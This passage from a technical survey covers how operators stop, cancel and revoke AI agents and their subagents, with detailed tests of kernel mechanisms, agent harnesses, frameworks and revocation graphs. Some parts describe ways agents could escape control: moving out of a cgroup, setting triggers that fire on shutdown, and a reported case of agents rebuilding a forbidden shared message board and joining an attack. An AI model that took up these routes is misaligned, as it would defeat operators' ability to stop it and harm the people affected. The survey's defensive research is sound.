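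The cache daemon survives every time. That may be what the developer wants, since she will probably build again. If an AI agent had run the build, its operator might not know the daemon existed.

### Control groups, PID namespaces and job objects

Heo explains in the Linux kernel's guide to control groups, or cgroups, that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a new process starts in its parent's. Calling setsid does not change a process's cgroup. If the login system puts the developer's shell in a cgroup of its own, everything in the tables above is in that cgroup, including the cache daemon.

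Since Linux 5.14, released in 2021, a supervisor has been able to kill every process in a control group (cgroup) with one command. Writing "1" to the group's cgroup.kill file makes the kernel send SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and in the cgroups below it. Before that, a supervisor had to read the list of members, kill each one and repeat until the list was empty, and a program that forked fast enough could stay ahead. The new command also kills any processes forked while it is running. Brauner (2021), who developed it, notes that a caller inside the cgroup is killed too, so the supervisor has to be outside it.

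A process cannot leave a cgroup by forking, but someone with enough permission can move it. The Linux kernel's *Control Group v2* documentation says that this takes only writing the PID to a file in the new cgroup. Any children the process has already started stay in the old cgroup. An agent that runs as the administrator could therefore move itself out before the operator tries to stop it.

A PID namespace is harder to escape. It gives a set of processes their own numbering, and the first one gets PID 1 and acts as init for the rest. Kerrisk notes in *pid_namespaces.7* that orphans inside the namespace normally go to that process rather than the machine's own init. When that process ends, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace. A process can't change its own PID namespace. It can put new children into a nested namespace, but those die with the outer one as well. Linux containers,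 which package a program with the files it needs, usually combine a PID namespace with a cgroup.

Ending a Windows process doesn't end the processes it created, but a supervisor can put a process in a job object, and any processes it then creates join the job by default. With the "kill on close" setting, Windows ends every process in the job when the last open handle (a program's reference to a system object) to the job closes. If the supervisor holds the only handle and crashes, Windows closes the handle and ends the whole job. Deochake's heartbeats also take effect without a message when the parent stops, but they only block the subagents' calls and don't end their processes.

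The setting fails if a process inside the job inherits a copy of the handle, because that copy keeps the job open. The job's creator can also allow child processes to break away, and a process started through WMI, a Windows management service, runs outside the job.

### What killing the container misses

Each of these methods covers only processes that descend from a member, so they miss work that a program asks an outside service to start. If the developer's build runs a Docker container, the container's processes belong to the Docker service and sit in a different cgroup. If the build schedules a job with cron, the Unix timer, the cron service starts that job at the set time. A command sent to another computer runs in that computer's process tree, which the local kernel doesn't manage. Zhu and Wang's queued message is the same problem with an outside provider.

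Agents can hand work to other services during routine tasks, since any agent with a shell can add a line to the cron schedule. To stop everything, an operator has to find each such request and cancel it with the service that accepted it. It is easier to prevent these requests by running the agent in a container without access to Docker, cron or the network, although the agent can then do much less.

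Killing a process is also separate from taking away its rights, and neither can replace the other. According to *credentials(7)*, a child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs. It also gets a copy of the parent's environment variables, which often hold passwords and tokens. If an administrator removes a user from the group that can read the payroll files, processes the user has already started keep the old membership. Changing a token in the parent's environment does not change the child's copy. A process that has already opened a file can usually keep reading it after someone tightens the file's permissions, much as a System R transaction could continue after a revocation. Killing the process ends all these uses, but a token it sent elsewhere still works.

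### Five processes with one parent each

The five-party example doesn't fit a process tree, because a process can't have two parents. Suppose a supervisor, P, starts agents A and B. A starts a search index, C, which starts a helper, D. B also uses C, over a local connection, but the kernel doesn't record that dependency.

If P kills only A's process, C and D keep running. If P is a subreaper, C becomes P's child and D stays under C, which is close to the result of noncascading revocation in a database. If P kills A's cgroup instead, C and D die, and B's next search fails. The kernel can't prevent this over-revocation because it has no record that B uses C. P could avoid both outcomes by starting C itself in a separate cgroup, just as a landowner who dismisses his solicitor can keep the auctioneer the solicitor chose. P would then have to decide when C is no longer needed.

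### The systemd dispute

In May 2016, a change to systemd, the init program in most Linux distributions, brought this kind of over-revocation to ordinary users. Systemd's login manager places each login session in its own cgroup. Starting with version 230, systemd by default killed any processes left in the session when the user logged out.

The case for the change was reasonable. Leftover processes use memory and processor time after the user believes she has logged out. They can also tie up devices. For example, an abandoned sound program can stop the next user from playing anything. Fedora's proposal also argues that the Unix tradition of letting processes survive logout probably arose because nobody could reliably find them all before cgroups.

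But many people relied on programs that kept running after logout. With screen and tmux, a user can start long work on a distant machine, log out and come back to it the next day. The new default killed these programs, along with those started with nohup. In a reply to *[ANNOUNCE] systemd v230*, the message that announced the release, one user objected that it also ended wget downloads running in the background. Users could still exempt a program by starting it through systemd as a separate unit, but they had to know to do so.

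These programs had a basis for running that did not depend on the session. The user's account was still valid, and she had typed nohup so that the command would outlast the session. systemd treated the session as the source of a program's right to run, whereas its users thought the right came from their account. Fedora proposed requiring an explicit step for a program to outlast its session, which seems sensible for a stray sound program. But nohup already was an explicit step, and the new default ignored it.

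Debian, another distribution, went back to the old default within days, in a change Pitt (2016) made on 29 May, *Re-disable logind's KillUserProcesses option by default*. Fedora had also kept the old default, but its engineering committee voted 7–0 in July to adopt the new one on condition that screen, tmux, nohup and disown (a bash command that detaches a job) worked with it first. In the discussion (Fedora, 2016), a former system administrator supported the change because junior staff spent too much time clearing escaped processes off computing machines. Another participant complained that users couldn't find out from the system log why their program had died. The proposal's owner later postponed it, and a test version of Fedora 26 still had the option off.

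Distributions still have different defaults for `KillUserProcesses=`. The manual page *logind.conf(5)* lists "yes" and warns that this breaks screen and tmux unless the user moves them out of the session. Arch Linux's version of the page lists "no".

*Systemd Linger* (2026), a blog post by a Linux administrator, reports that Debian still lets processes keep running after logout. He had set the system to kill them at logout for a group of less experienced users, whose desktop programs misbehaved and kept running, and this reduced their problems. He also describes an account that had "linger" switched on after a friend used it to try several AI programs. On Debian, this setting starts a user's background services before anyone logs in. He presumes that one of the installers switched it on without asking. With linger on, an AI tool installed as such a service would start again whenever the machine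 rebooted, even if its user never logged in again.

### Deletion in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, keeps the record of dependence that a Unix kernel lacks. An operator describes what should run as objects in a central store. For example, a Deployment object creates a ReplicaSet, which keeps a set number of copies running, and the ReplicaSet creates Pods, each holding one or more containers. Every object can carry owner references, which name the objects it depends on. A component called the garbage collector follows them when somebody deletes an owner, in one of three ways:

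| Mode | The owner | Its dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Background (the usual default) | Disappears at once | The garbage collector deletes them afterwards |
| Foreground | Stays, marked for deletion, until its dependents have gone | The garbage collector deletes them first |
| Orphan | Disappears | Stay, without the reference to the owner |

Background deletion removes the owner from the store, but its containers may still be running. Kubernetes normally sends a container SIGTERM, then SIGKILL if it is still running 30 seconds later. An operator who wants to know when the work has stopped should use foreground deletion, which removes the owner last. It waits only for dependents whose owner reference is marked as blocking the owner's deletion, but the standard controllers set this automatically.

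Orphan deletion lets an operator replace a controller without stopping its Pods. The new ReplicaSet adopts the Pods left behind if its selector matches their labels and, unlike init, manages them.

An object may have several owners, and the garbage collector deletes it only when all of them are gone. So if C lists both A and B as owners and D lists C, deleting A in background or foreground mode removes A from C's list and leaves C and D running. Unlike in System R, the dates of the references don't matter. But the collector checks only direct owners, so by this rule, if C and D each listed the other as an owner, neither would be deleted after A and B were gone. Griffiths and Wade designed their timestamps to solve this kind of circular dependency.

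Owner references have limits too. An object's owner can't be in another namespace (a division of the store, often one per team), so a shared subagent that belongs to another team isn't deleted with the agent that uses it. If an agent in a Pod creates objects without owner references, they also remain after the agent is deleted. And a deletion takes effect only when the machine running the Pod receives it. If that machine loses its connection, the Pod stays in the store, marked as terminating. An operator can force the deletion, but this removes the Pod's record without waiting for confirmation that the container has stopped, so it may still be running.

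### Killing by name

An owner reference includes a unique identifier as well as a name, because a new object may reuse the name of a deleted one. Coding agents often lack such a record. To stop a program they started earlier, they search the running processes for its name and kill every match.

An agent that stops processes can end its own session. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked several agents to write software to analyse videos of fruit flies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this in the middle of the task in 2 of 27 trials.

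The cause was the way the agent had been launched. Its launcher put the whole task description on the command line, including the name of the script the agent had to write, fly_pipeline. In one trial, the agent had started that script in the background and then decided to make it faster. To stop the old copy, it searched the process list for "fly_pipeline". The command excluded its own search from the results but not the agent, whose command line contained the same word.

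The agents also made mistakes when they killed the process they meant to kill. Four times, an agent stopped a training run because it mistook the run's processor time, which adds up the work of all the machine's cores, for the time since the run started. One agent concluded that a script had been running for 7.6 hours. In the four cases, the agents overestimated the running time by a factor of 13 to 42.

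Two trials in 27 can't establish how common self-termination is, and a different launcher might prevent it. The risk also exists in Quine, which, like Claude Code, passes each agent its task on the command line, so a search for a file name could match a parent or sibling working on the same file.

In the fly trial, the agent received a process number, 6230, when it started the script. A signal to that number would not have killed the agent, but the command had started several processes, and some might have kept running. If the agent had started the script in a separate cgroup, it could have killed every process in it without killing itself.

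## Stop and cancel controls for AI agents

Most people stop an AI agent by pressing Stop in its window, not by killing its processes. The program that runs the agent, which builders call a harness, then has to work out what else should end. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines a harness as everything needed between a person and the company that supplies the model. The harness sends requests to the model, runs tools, asks for permission and stores the conversation. Many developers build theirs on an agent framework, a library such as LangGraph that supplies the common parts.

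The model only writes text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a file to read or an email to send. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. If the model writes several calls in one reply, the harness may run them in parallel. One of the tools may start a subagent, which is another loop of the same kind with its own conversation and tool calls.

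A harness can easily end its own loop by no longer sending requests to the model, but the work that loop started is harder to stop. A command may be running in a separate process, a tool may be running on another thread inside the harness, and a subagent may have started commands of its own. A question such as "Allow this command?" may still be open on the user's screen. The harness has to handle each of these separately.

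### What Stop does in coding agents

Joshi wrote down a rule for stopping and tested it on Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi also built. The rule has five parts:

1. Once the harness accepts a stop, no new tool starts and no new request goes to the model.
2. The harness withdraws every open approval request.
3. The subagents stop, and the harness records who stopped them.
4. The harness later tells the model only what is true about the stop.
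5. The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct status code.

Crewroom passed its tests for the first three parts of the rule and failed the other two. In three runs out of three, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command and the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command. The command still finished its work, and the program then exited with the code for success. This failure doesn't break the first part of the rule, which forbids new tools but doesn't cover tools already running. By contrast, when the harness's engine crashed during a command, the command stopped too, also in three runs out of three.

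The second part of the rule deals with late clicks. Suppose a user presses Stop while an approval request is open, then clicks Allow out of habit. If the harness hasn't withdrawn the request, the command runs. The harness also has to tell the model that the request was withdrawn, because a message like "denied, do not retry" will lead the model to act as if the user had refused it, when the user hadn't made a decision.

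A stop can also race with a tool that is about to start. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step may still run that tool, so Joshi recommends checking before every tool and every request to the model. Joshi's tests press Stop at six points in a turn and repeat two of these cases thirty times to catch races. One stop test still failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. These are one developer's tests of one program, so they are weak evidence of how other harnesses behave.

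Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three widely used coding agents five times each and checked the results by inspecting the machine afterwards, without relying on what each program reported. Claude Code's tool for stopping background tasks reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running as an orphan under init. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, could list background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its task numbers referred to a shell wrapped around the process. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the task correctly by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session, but this would probably miss a program that had moved to its own session, like the cache daemon in the developer's build.

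Li and colleagues ran all three programs with the same model and no user present. They have reported their findings to the vendors, so later versions may behave differently. In all 45 runs testing subagent permissions, a subagent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. A subagent that keeps running after the user stops its parent may therefore have as much access to the user's files as the parent had.

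### Six frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined whether the frameworks that AI agents run on do what their controls imply. Khan specified four conditions: nothing that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision; a rejected action never happens; each action happens at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes; and the run has no further effect on the outside world once the user has seen a cancellation or timeout. An action counts as having happened when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it has handed an email over for delivery.

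Khan tested this with very small workflows in which a tool adds a line to a log. The log shows when each action happened and how many times. The workflows didn't use a model, so the results depend only on the framework. Khan found four failures.

The most serious problem involves siblings, which are actions that run in parallel in the same step. Suppose an agent is about to pay the scaffolders a deposit and email the customer a start date. The developer has required the owner's approval for the payment, and the email goes out while the owner is deciding. He then rejects the payment because he doesn't want the job to start, but the customer already has the date.

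A tool that is already running may finish its work after a cancellation or after the framework reports a timeout. A framework may also resume an approved step by running it again from the beginning. If the step sent an email before the approval request, the recipient gets the email twice.

The table shows which failures Khan reproduced in each framework. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. A dash means the test didn't apply or Khan didn't run it.

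| Failure | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling acts during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No approval gate | Yes |
| Action repeats after approval | Yes | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Tool on a separate thread finishes after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Asynchronous tool finishes after cancellation | No | – | No | No | – | Yes |
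| Tool finishes after a reported timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The two cancellation rows differ because of how programs wait. An asynchronous Python function hands back control whenever it waits, and the framework can cancel it then. A function on a separate thread never hands back control, and Python has no safe way to interrupt it. In JavaScript, even asynchronous work continues after cancellation, because nothing can interrupt a chain of operations once it has started. A developer who rewrites a tool for speed could therefore change whether cancelling works without changing the button the user sees.

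CrewAI reports timeouts accurately, but only after the work has finished, so the deadline has no effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers set a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt. That seems the most honest solution, since developers learn that the timeout wouldn't work before anyone relies on it.

Khan doesn't claim that these are all bugs, since no framework formally promises the four conditions and LangGraph's documentation states that a resumed step starts again from the beginning. Khan objects that the controls' names and the vendors' descriptions lead operators to expect more than they get. Khan found no documentation warning that siblings carry on during a pause.

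Because a common suggestion is to use a more robust engine, Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records the result of each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat an action after approval. But a sibling still acted during the pause, and a tool on a separate thread still finished after cancellation unless it regularly reported to Temporal that it was still running. A running tool receives the cancellation through those reports.

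### How often it matters

The sibling failure can happen only when a model writes the risky call alongside another one. Khan gave five models ten tasks, a hundred times each. GPT-4o did this in 14% of the runs where it made the risky call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and one DeepSeek model never did. Khan then connected four models to LangGraph for the three most troublesome tasks. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the risky action took place while the run was waiting for approval.

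That figure depends on Khan's choice to run the risky action in parallel with the approval request instead of after it. Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions in the same step as the gate ran during the pause, but none of the 363 actions behind the gate did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. Developers who put an approval request before every risky action should therefore be safe from this failure in LangGraph, but those who expect a single request to pause everything won't be.

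The models also behaved better on tasks that Khan hadn't written. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and a Claude model usually made one change at a time, although GPT-4o combined two in 9 of its 52 replies that contained a risky call. But when Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of job that plainly needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs. Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may combine calls more or less often, but the framework results don't depend on how often models do this.

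Users have run into some of these failures. Khan found thirteen public bug reports, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow kept running after someone cancelled the run. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out. None of the thirteen describes a sibling that acted while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is possible, but this failure, the most serious one, has no confirmed case outside the laboratory.

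### Asking and refusing

A request to stop has to travel from the user to the harness, then to the agent, its subagents and their tools, and each of them has to act on it. A check at the point of use can refuse the next action without any of them cooperating. Deochake's gateway stopped even a subagent that ignored its refusals.

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, applies this to stop controls. It is a separate program that every tool has to consult before it acts. The tool sends the number of its run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these steps:

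1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action once, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

SoundGate checks for cancellation first, so a late approval can't revive a cancelled run. It also drops any actions it was holding for that run. The framework can still leave a thread running after the user presses Stop, but if that thread tries to send an email, SoundGate blocks it.

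SoundGate blocked all the failures on all six frameworks, and the 1,200 runs with live models produced no early actions. On τ-bench, it added about a millisecond to each change an agent made and didn't refuse any legitimate changes.

These results hold only for tools that consult the gate. A tool that a developer forgets to connect acts as freely as before. Khan's answer is to have the operating system block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time somebody uses it. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions. The gate also can't recognise a repeat if a tool creates a new key for each attempt, and it refuses the second of two different actions that share a key.

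Refusing actions has other limits that come from the design. An action that SoundGate releases a moment before the user presses Stop will still happen. A subagent that can't act may keep running and using paid model time. Refusal can also leave a job half done, for example when the agent has taken a customer's payment but can no longer place the order. Operators therefore need both controls, so that refusal protects the outside world while the request to stop passes down to the subagents.

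Cancellation in SoundGate also applies to one run at a time, and the gate keeps no record of which run started which. If a framework gives each subagent its own run number, cancelling the parent's run leaves the subagent's actions valid. The developer would have to give the parent and all its subagents the same run number or cancel each run separately.

In the five-party example, let P be a user with two agents, A and B. Both agents give work to a subagent, C, which starts another subagent, D. P presses Stop on A. The table covers the case where the framework doesn't pass the stop down and each action reaches the gate with the number of the job it belongs to.

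| What the control does | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels only A's own task | Continues with A's work and B's | Continues |
| Cancels the whole workflow | Stops, although B still needs it | Stops |
| Refuses actions from A's run at the gate | Can act for B but not for A | Depends on which job C started it for |

The gate gives the best result here, but only if C doesn't put B's number on A's job. Zhu and Wang's explicit switch is meant to remove that risk.

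### One agent or the whole workflow

Current software usually offers a choice between the first two rows of that table. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google introduced so that agents from different makers can pass tasks to each other, has a cancel command that applies to individual tasks. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares it with LangGraph's controls and with the paper's own system.

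Their tests concern bad data, not withdrawn authority. One agent produces a faulty output, other agents read it, and an alert then identifies the fault. The researchers counted a run as clean if no agent acted on the bad data after the alert. They also measured how much unaffected work survived without having to be repeated.

| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
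| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK, pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK, cut the fewest permissions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Those agents weren't necessarily its subagents, so cascading the cancellation down the delegation chain could have missed them too. In ten further runs, the affected agents also started new tasks, and cancelling only the faulty agent failed every time. When LangGraph returned to a checkpoint, it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions, such as commands to devices.

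Cancelling pending actions wouldn't have helped much either. Across the workflows that Zhan and colleagues examined, agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions by the time of the alert. The other 75 would come from work that hadn't started. This strongly supports control at the point of use, because a command sent to work in progress can't reach work that hasn't started.

AIRLOCK passes every message and action through a program on each machine, which keeps a log. A central coordinator uses the logs to trace which agents have read bad data. It can then pause all of them or work out the smallest set of permissions to withdraw. In a test with real lamps and meeting rooms, the second method withdrew an assistant's permission to control devices but let it keep answering questions about the day's schedule. The assistant answered five out of six correctly, compared with none when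 AIRLOCK paused it.

The program on each machine also resolves a race condition that SoundGate does not. It checks each action again just before carrying it out, using a lock that incoming stop commands also need. A stop therefore takes effect either before the action, preventing it, or after it.

The comparison favours AIRLOCK in some ways. The researchers built it and told it exactly which output was bad, and the comparison with A2A and LangGraph used simple programs in place of language models. AIRLOCK also performed poorly at a larger scale. With 63 agents, each on a separate logical site, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. AIRLOCK did at least detect that it couldn't confirm containment in those runs, and it released no holds early.

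### Stopping a whole fleet

An operator with hundreds of agents may not have time to work out which ones are affected. Even stopping them all may not be enough, as OpenAI found in July 2026. During an internal security evaluation, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart set up a shared message board. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the storage that held the board, but within two days newly started agents had built another one. About 1,200 agents used it, and some 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

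The halt ended the running agents but evidently left in place the conditions that had let them cooperate. The next agents started with similar tasks and enough shared access to cooperate again. A stop that covers a fleet therefore has to cover future agents too, either by withdrawing the credentials and shared storage they would receive or by not starting any until somebody has reviewed them.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a more thorough procedure, called coordinated shutdown. The operator has to keep records of everything that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions it uses, in a place that the agents can't alter. When the time comes to stop, the shutdown controller does the following:

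1. It uses the records to find all the related work.
2. It disables any task that the stop itself would trigger.
3. If a service has to keep running, it hands the service to a trusted replacement.
4. It stops the agents, cancels running and pending tasks, switches off schedules and revokes access.
5. It disables saved instructions and settings that could start the work again.

The second step deals with programs that an agent might have set up to start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from it, the reverse of Deochake's heartbeats. Stopping the agent would start the task, so the operator has to know which programs are monitoring the signal before stopping it.

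Lu would also stop the agents that help run an evaluation, for example by preparing tasks or reviewing results, because they can behave unsafely too. Before a restart, the configuration and any stored data that the new agents will use need a separate review. In the July case, that review would have been the time to ask why the agents had been able to set up a message board.

The procedure is a design, and Lu reports no tests of it. It depends heavily on the records. If they are incomplete, the operator can't tell which tasks belong to the agents in question, and may have to interrupt unrelated ones.

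Finding every hidden trigger takes time, but Lu says that activity which could affect real people must stop at once. An operator could first cut off the whole fleet's access at a boundary outside the agents' control, then search the records for triggers. A task triggered by the stop would still start, but it couldn't reach anything beyond that boundary. However, healthy agents would lose access too, and jobs already queued outside the boundary would still run.

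## Shared, copied and replaced AI agents

Cutting off a whole fleet of agents also stops those that never depended on the withdrawn authority. An operator with a record of every grant can identify the agents that did depend on it. Liu and colleagues define this set exactly in VERA, their proposal for revocation among AI agents.

Let the five parties be AI agents, and draw each grant as a link from the agent that made it to the agent that received it. P is a root, meaning that everyone accepts its authority without further proof. For a graph G, reach(G) is the set of agents that a path of links connects to a root, including the root itself. If somebody withdraws the link e, the agents that should lose their authority are

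T = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

The sign ∖ means "leaving out", so T contains the agents that a root could reach before the cut but can't reach after it. Before P withdraws its grant to A, the reachable agents are P, A, B, C and D. Afterward they are P, B, C and D, so T contains only A.

Among agents that had authority before the cut, T contains exactly those whose every path from a root used the cut link. If an agent has a path that avoids the link, the cut leaves that path intact, so the agent is still reachable and isn't in T. If all its paths use the link, the cut breaks them all, so the agent is no longer reachable and is in T.

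Finding T takes two searches of the graph, one with the link and one without it. For 2,000 agents, this took about two milliseconds. Liu and colleagues rule out circles of grants by treating each repeated call as a new event. The definition would handle circles even without this rule, because agents that authorise only each other have no path from a root.

### Several withdrawals at once

The same formula works for a group of links, so it includes C and D when P withdraws its grants to A and B together. Calculating each withdrawal separately misses them. Liu and colleagues generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents and sampled 39,991 groups of two to four grants to the same shared agent. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups. When this happened, typically one agent, and at most five, kept authority it should have lost.

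Software can avoid the error by deleting the first link before it calculates the effect of the second. That doesn't help if two servers handle the two withdrawals at the same moment, each using the old graph. Withdrawals tend to come in groups when something has gone wrong, such as when a thief has the key that signed several grants, and that is a bad time to miss somebody.

### Convincing another organisation

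If D belongs to another company, that company may not want to take P's word for which agents have lost authority, and P may not want to show it the whole graph. VERA lets P send a proof instead. It sorts all the agents into two lists, those that lose authority and those that keep it, and the other company checks three things:

1. Each agent on the "keep" list comes with a path of signed, unrevoked links from a root.
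2. Each agent on the "lose" list comes with a complete, signed list of the grants it has accepted. Any that nobody has revoked must come from other agents on the "lose" list.
3. The two lists don't overlap, and together they match a signed roster of every agent that had authority.

The second check stops P from hiding B's grant to make C look unsupported. C's organisation signed the list of C's grants, so a missing grant can be detected. The software rejected all 40 attempted forgeries of this kind. The proof is about two thirds the size of the full signed record, so the gain in privacy is modest. The check also depends on honest organisations, since one that signs two contradictory lists could still deceive the others.

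### How often agents share

Liu and colleagues traced 25 LangGraph combinations, made up of seven fixed workflows and a grid of 18 customer-support cases. They ran each combination 20 times, giving 500 runs and 2,000 delegations. In eight of the 13 combinations with a shared agent, the agent was shared across organisations.

They then withdrew grants one at a time, 1,960 times in all. A cascade from the recipient downwards removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. A cascade that stopped at the organisation's border did so in 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the agents to be removed spanned more than one organisation. In the 320 withdrawals where the recipient had another parent, the downward cascade always removed the recipient, while VERA's rule never did.

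The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a downward cascade always removes the recipient and so was bound to fail all 320 cases, while VERA's rule was bound to pass them because it defines the right answer. The 20 runs of each combination were also identical, so there were probably only 16 distinct cases. The study does show that such cases occur in ordinary-looking workflows, although Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves.

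They also looked at 28 LangGraph applications published by other people. Of the 47 graphs in these applications, 31 had a step with more than one parent. This is weaker evidence of shared authority than it appears, because the graphs came from reading the code, and a step in a program's flow isn't always an agent with its own authority.

The downward cascade did much worse on large random graphs. When each new agent had links from two or four earlier ones, the cascade removed too many agents every time. The average excess ranged from 6 agents in the sparser 100-agent graphs to 80 in the denser 2,000-agent graphs. Liu and colleagues call these stress tests, and nobody has shown that real fleets of agents look like these graphs.

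### When C needs both parents

VERA's definition assumes that any one parent is enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other approval rules need a different calculation. Suppose P had required both A and B to approve C:

| P withdraws | Any one parent is enough | C needs both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | A loses authority | A, C and D lose authority |
| B | B loses authority | B, C and D lose authority |
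| A and B | All four lose authority | All four lose authority |

If every agent needs all its parents, the downward cascade that was wrong for VERA is correct. Adding up the effects of separate withdrawals is also safe, because any single loss removes everything below it. Both methods can fail under mixed rules. If C needed two of three approvals, one withdrawal would change nothing, but a second would end C's authority.

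The software also has to store the approval rule separately from the links, in a record that lists A and B as C's required approvers. Otherwise, once it deletes A's link, B is C's only parent, and C still passes a check that all its parents approve.

VERA also leaves delivery to some other system. Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for the delay by multiplying an agent's call rate by the sum of its credential's lifetime and the delivery time. An agent that makes 10 calls a second, with a one-minute credential and a delivery time of five seconds, could make 650 calls after the decision to revoke its authority.

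### What a system has to remember

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that an operator cannot rely on less than the full graph, such as a list of who currently has access. Suppose P authorises A, and A authorises C, which schedules a data export. In a second version, P has also authorised C directly. The same agents have access in both versions, and each agent has a path to the same others. If P withdraws its grant to A, the export must stop in the first version and go ahead in the second.

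The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose P and four agents form a line, each authorising the next. There are six possible shortcuts, meaning grants that skip at least one place in the line, and adding any of them doesn't change who can reach whom. So 64 (2^6) different sets of grants produce the same access. Any two of these sets differ in at least one shortcut, and revoking every other grant to that shortcut's recipient would leave the recipient with access only if the shortcut exists. A system that always decides correctly must therefore distinguish all 64 sets.

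With N agents below the root, there are N(N − 1)/2 shortcuts, and the system needs at least one bit of memory for each. Even under the most demanding rules in the paper, a hundred agents need only 10,000 bits for each right, a little over a kilobyte. Collecting the information is harder than storing it when some of the grants belong to another company.

Limiting each agent to one parent, as in Zhang and colleagues' role model, would reduce memory use further, but C could then never have independent support.

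Choi and colleagues also separate two rules for the grants a revoked agent has made. Under one, the system deletes them. Under the other, it keeps them dormant and restores them if the agent regains its authority. If P reinstates A after a month under the second rule, any agent that A had authorised gets its access back without anyone deciding that it should. That would be convenient if A had been dismissed by mistake, but dangerous after a theft.

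Choi and colleagues tested whether a capable language model could keep track of all this itself. They used pairs of stories with the same current permissions, the same revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A pair counted only if the model answered both correctly. Given the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right. Given a summary of at most 256 word fragments, it got none, because the two summaries in each pair were identical and the model had no way to tell the stories apart.

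They also had two smaller models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, keep their own notes as events arrived. The models got 57 and 61 pairs right out of 96, compared with 94 and 88 when given an exact record, which would have fit in the same space. Some of the notes were wrong, but good notes didn't guarantee correct answers. In one set of 32 pairs, Gemma's notes passed every test on 30, but it answered only 15 of those correctly.

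In a final test, Qwen tried eight unauthorised actions when nothing checked its decisions, and all eight took effect. In a separate run, it also tried eight, and a gate that consulted a trusted record blocked them all. The scenarios were artificial and the test covered few models, but the comparison is a good reason to keep the record of grants outside the model.

### Copies, successors and restored backups

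A graph of grants represents each agent as a single node, but software can be copied. A developer can start a second copy of C, replace A with an improved version, or restore either from yesterday's backup, and each resulting agent may hold a token that still works.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, treats restoring an agent from a backup as a security risk in its own right. The restored agent repeats work it no longer remembers, and because it words its requests slightly differently, outside services process them as new. It may send a payment twice or regain a permission that was revoked after the backup. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offer any way to roll an agent back, so there has been little study of how to do it safely.

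Copying can also multiply authority even when nobody has revoked anything. In an example from Zhu and Wang's paper on self-modifying agents, an agent is allowed to spend up to 100 units and run as one process. It produces two new versions of itself. A reviewer checks each version against the original's limits and approves both, so together they can spend 200 units. If one version kept access to confidential data and the other kept permission to send messages outside, they could also combine the two in a way that nobody approved.

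Zhu and Wang attach authority to a generation, which is one authorised lifetime of one version of an agent. A ledger that the agents can't alter gives each generation an identifier. The identifier is a hash of the generation's contents (including its code, choice of model and memory rules), its single parent, the marks of all its ancestors, and a number that the ledger issues only once. Two copies with identical code have different identifiers, so authority granted to one doesn't extend to the other.

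| Change | What the ledger does |
|---|---|
| Replacing an agent | Retires the old generation and activates the new one in a single step |
| Splitting it into copies | Retires the original and divides what is left of its budget among the copies |
| Restoring a backup | Registers the old software as a new generation, which needs a new approval |

A restored agent doesn't recover money it has already spent, because the ledger charges spending to the original grant. In one test, an agent used 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

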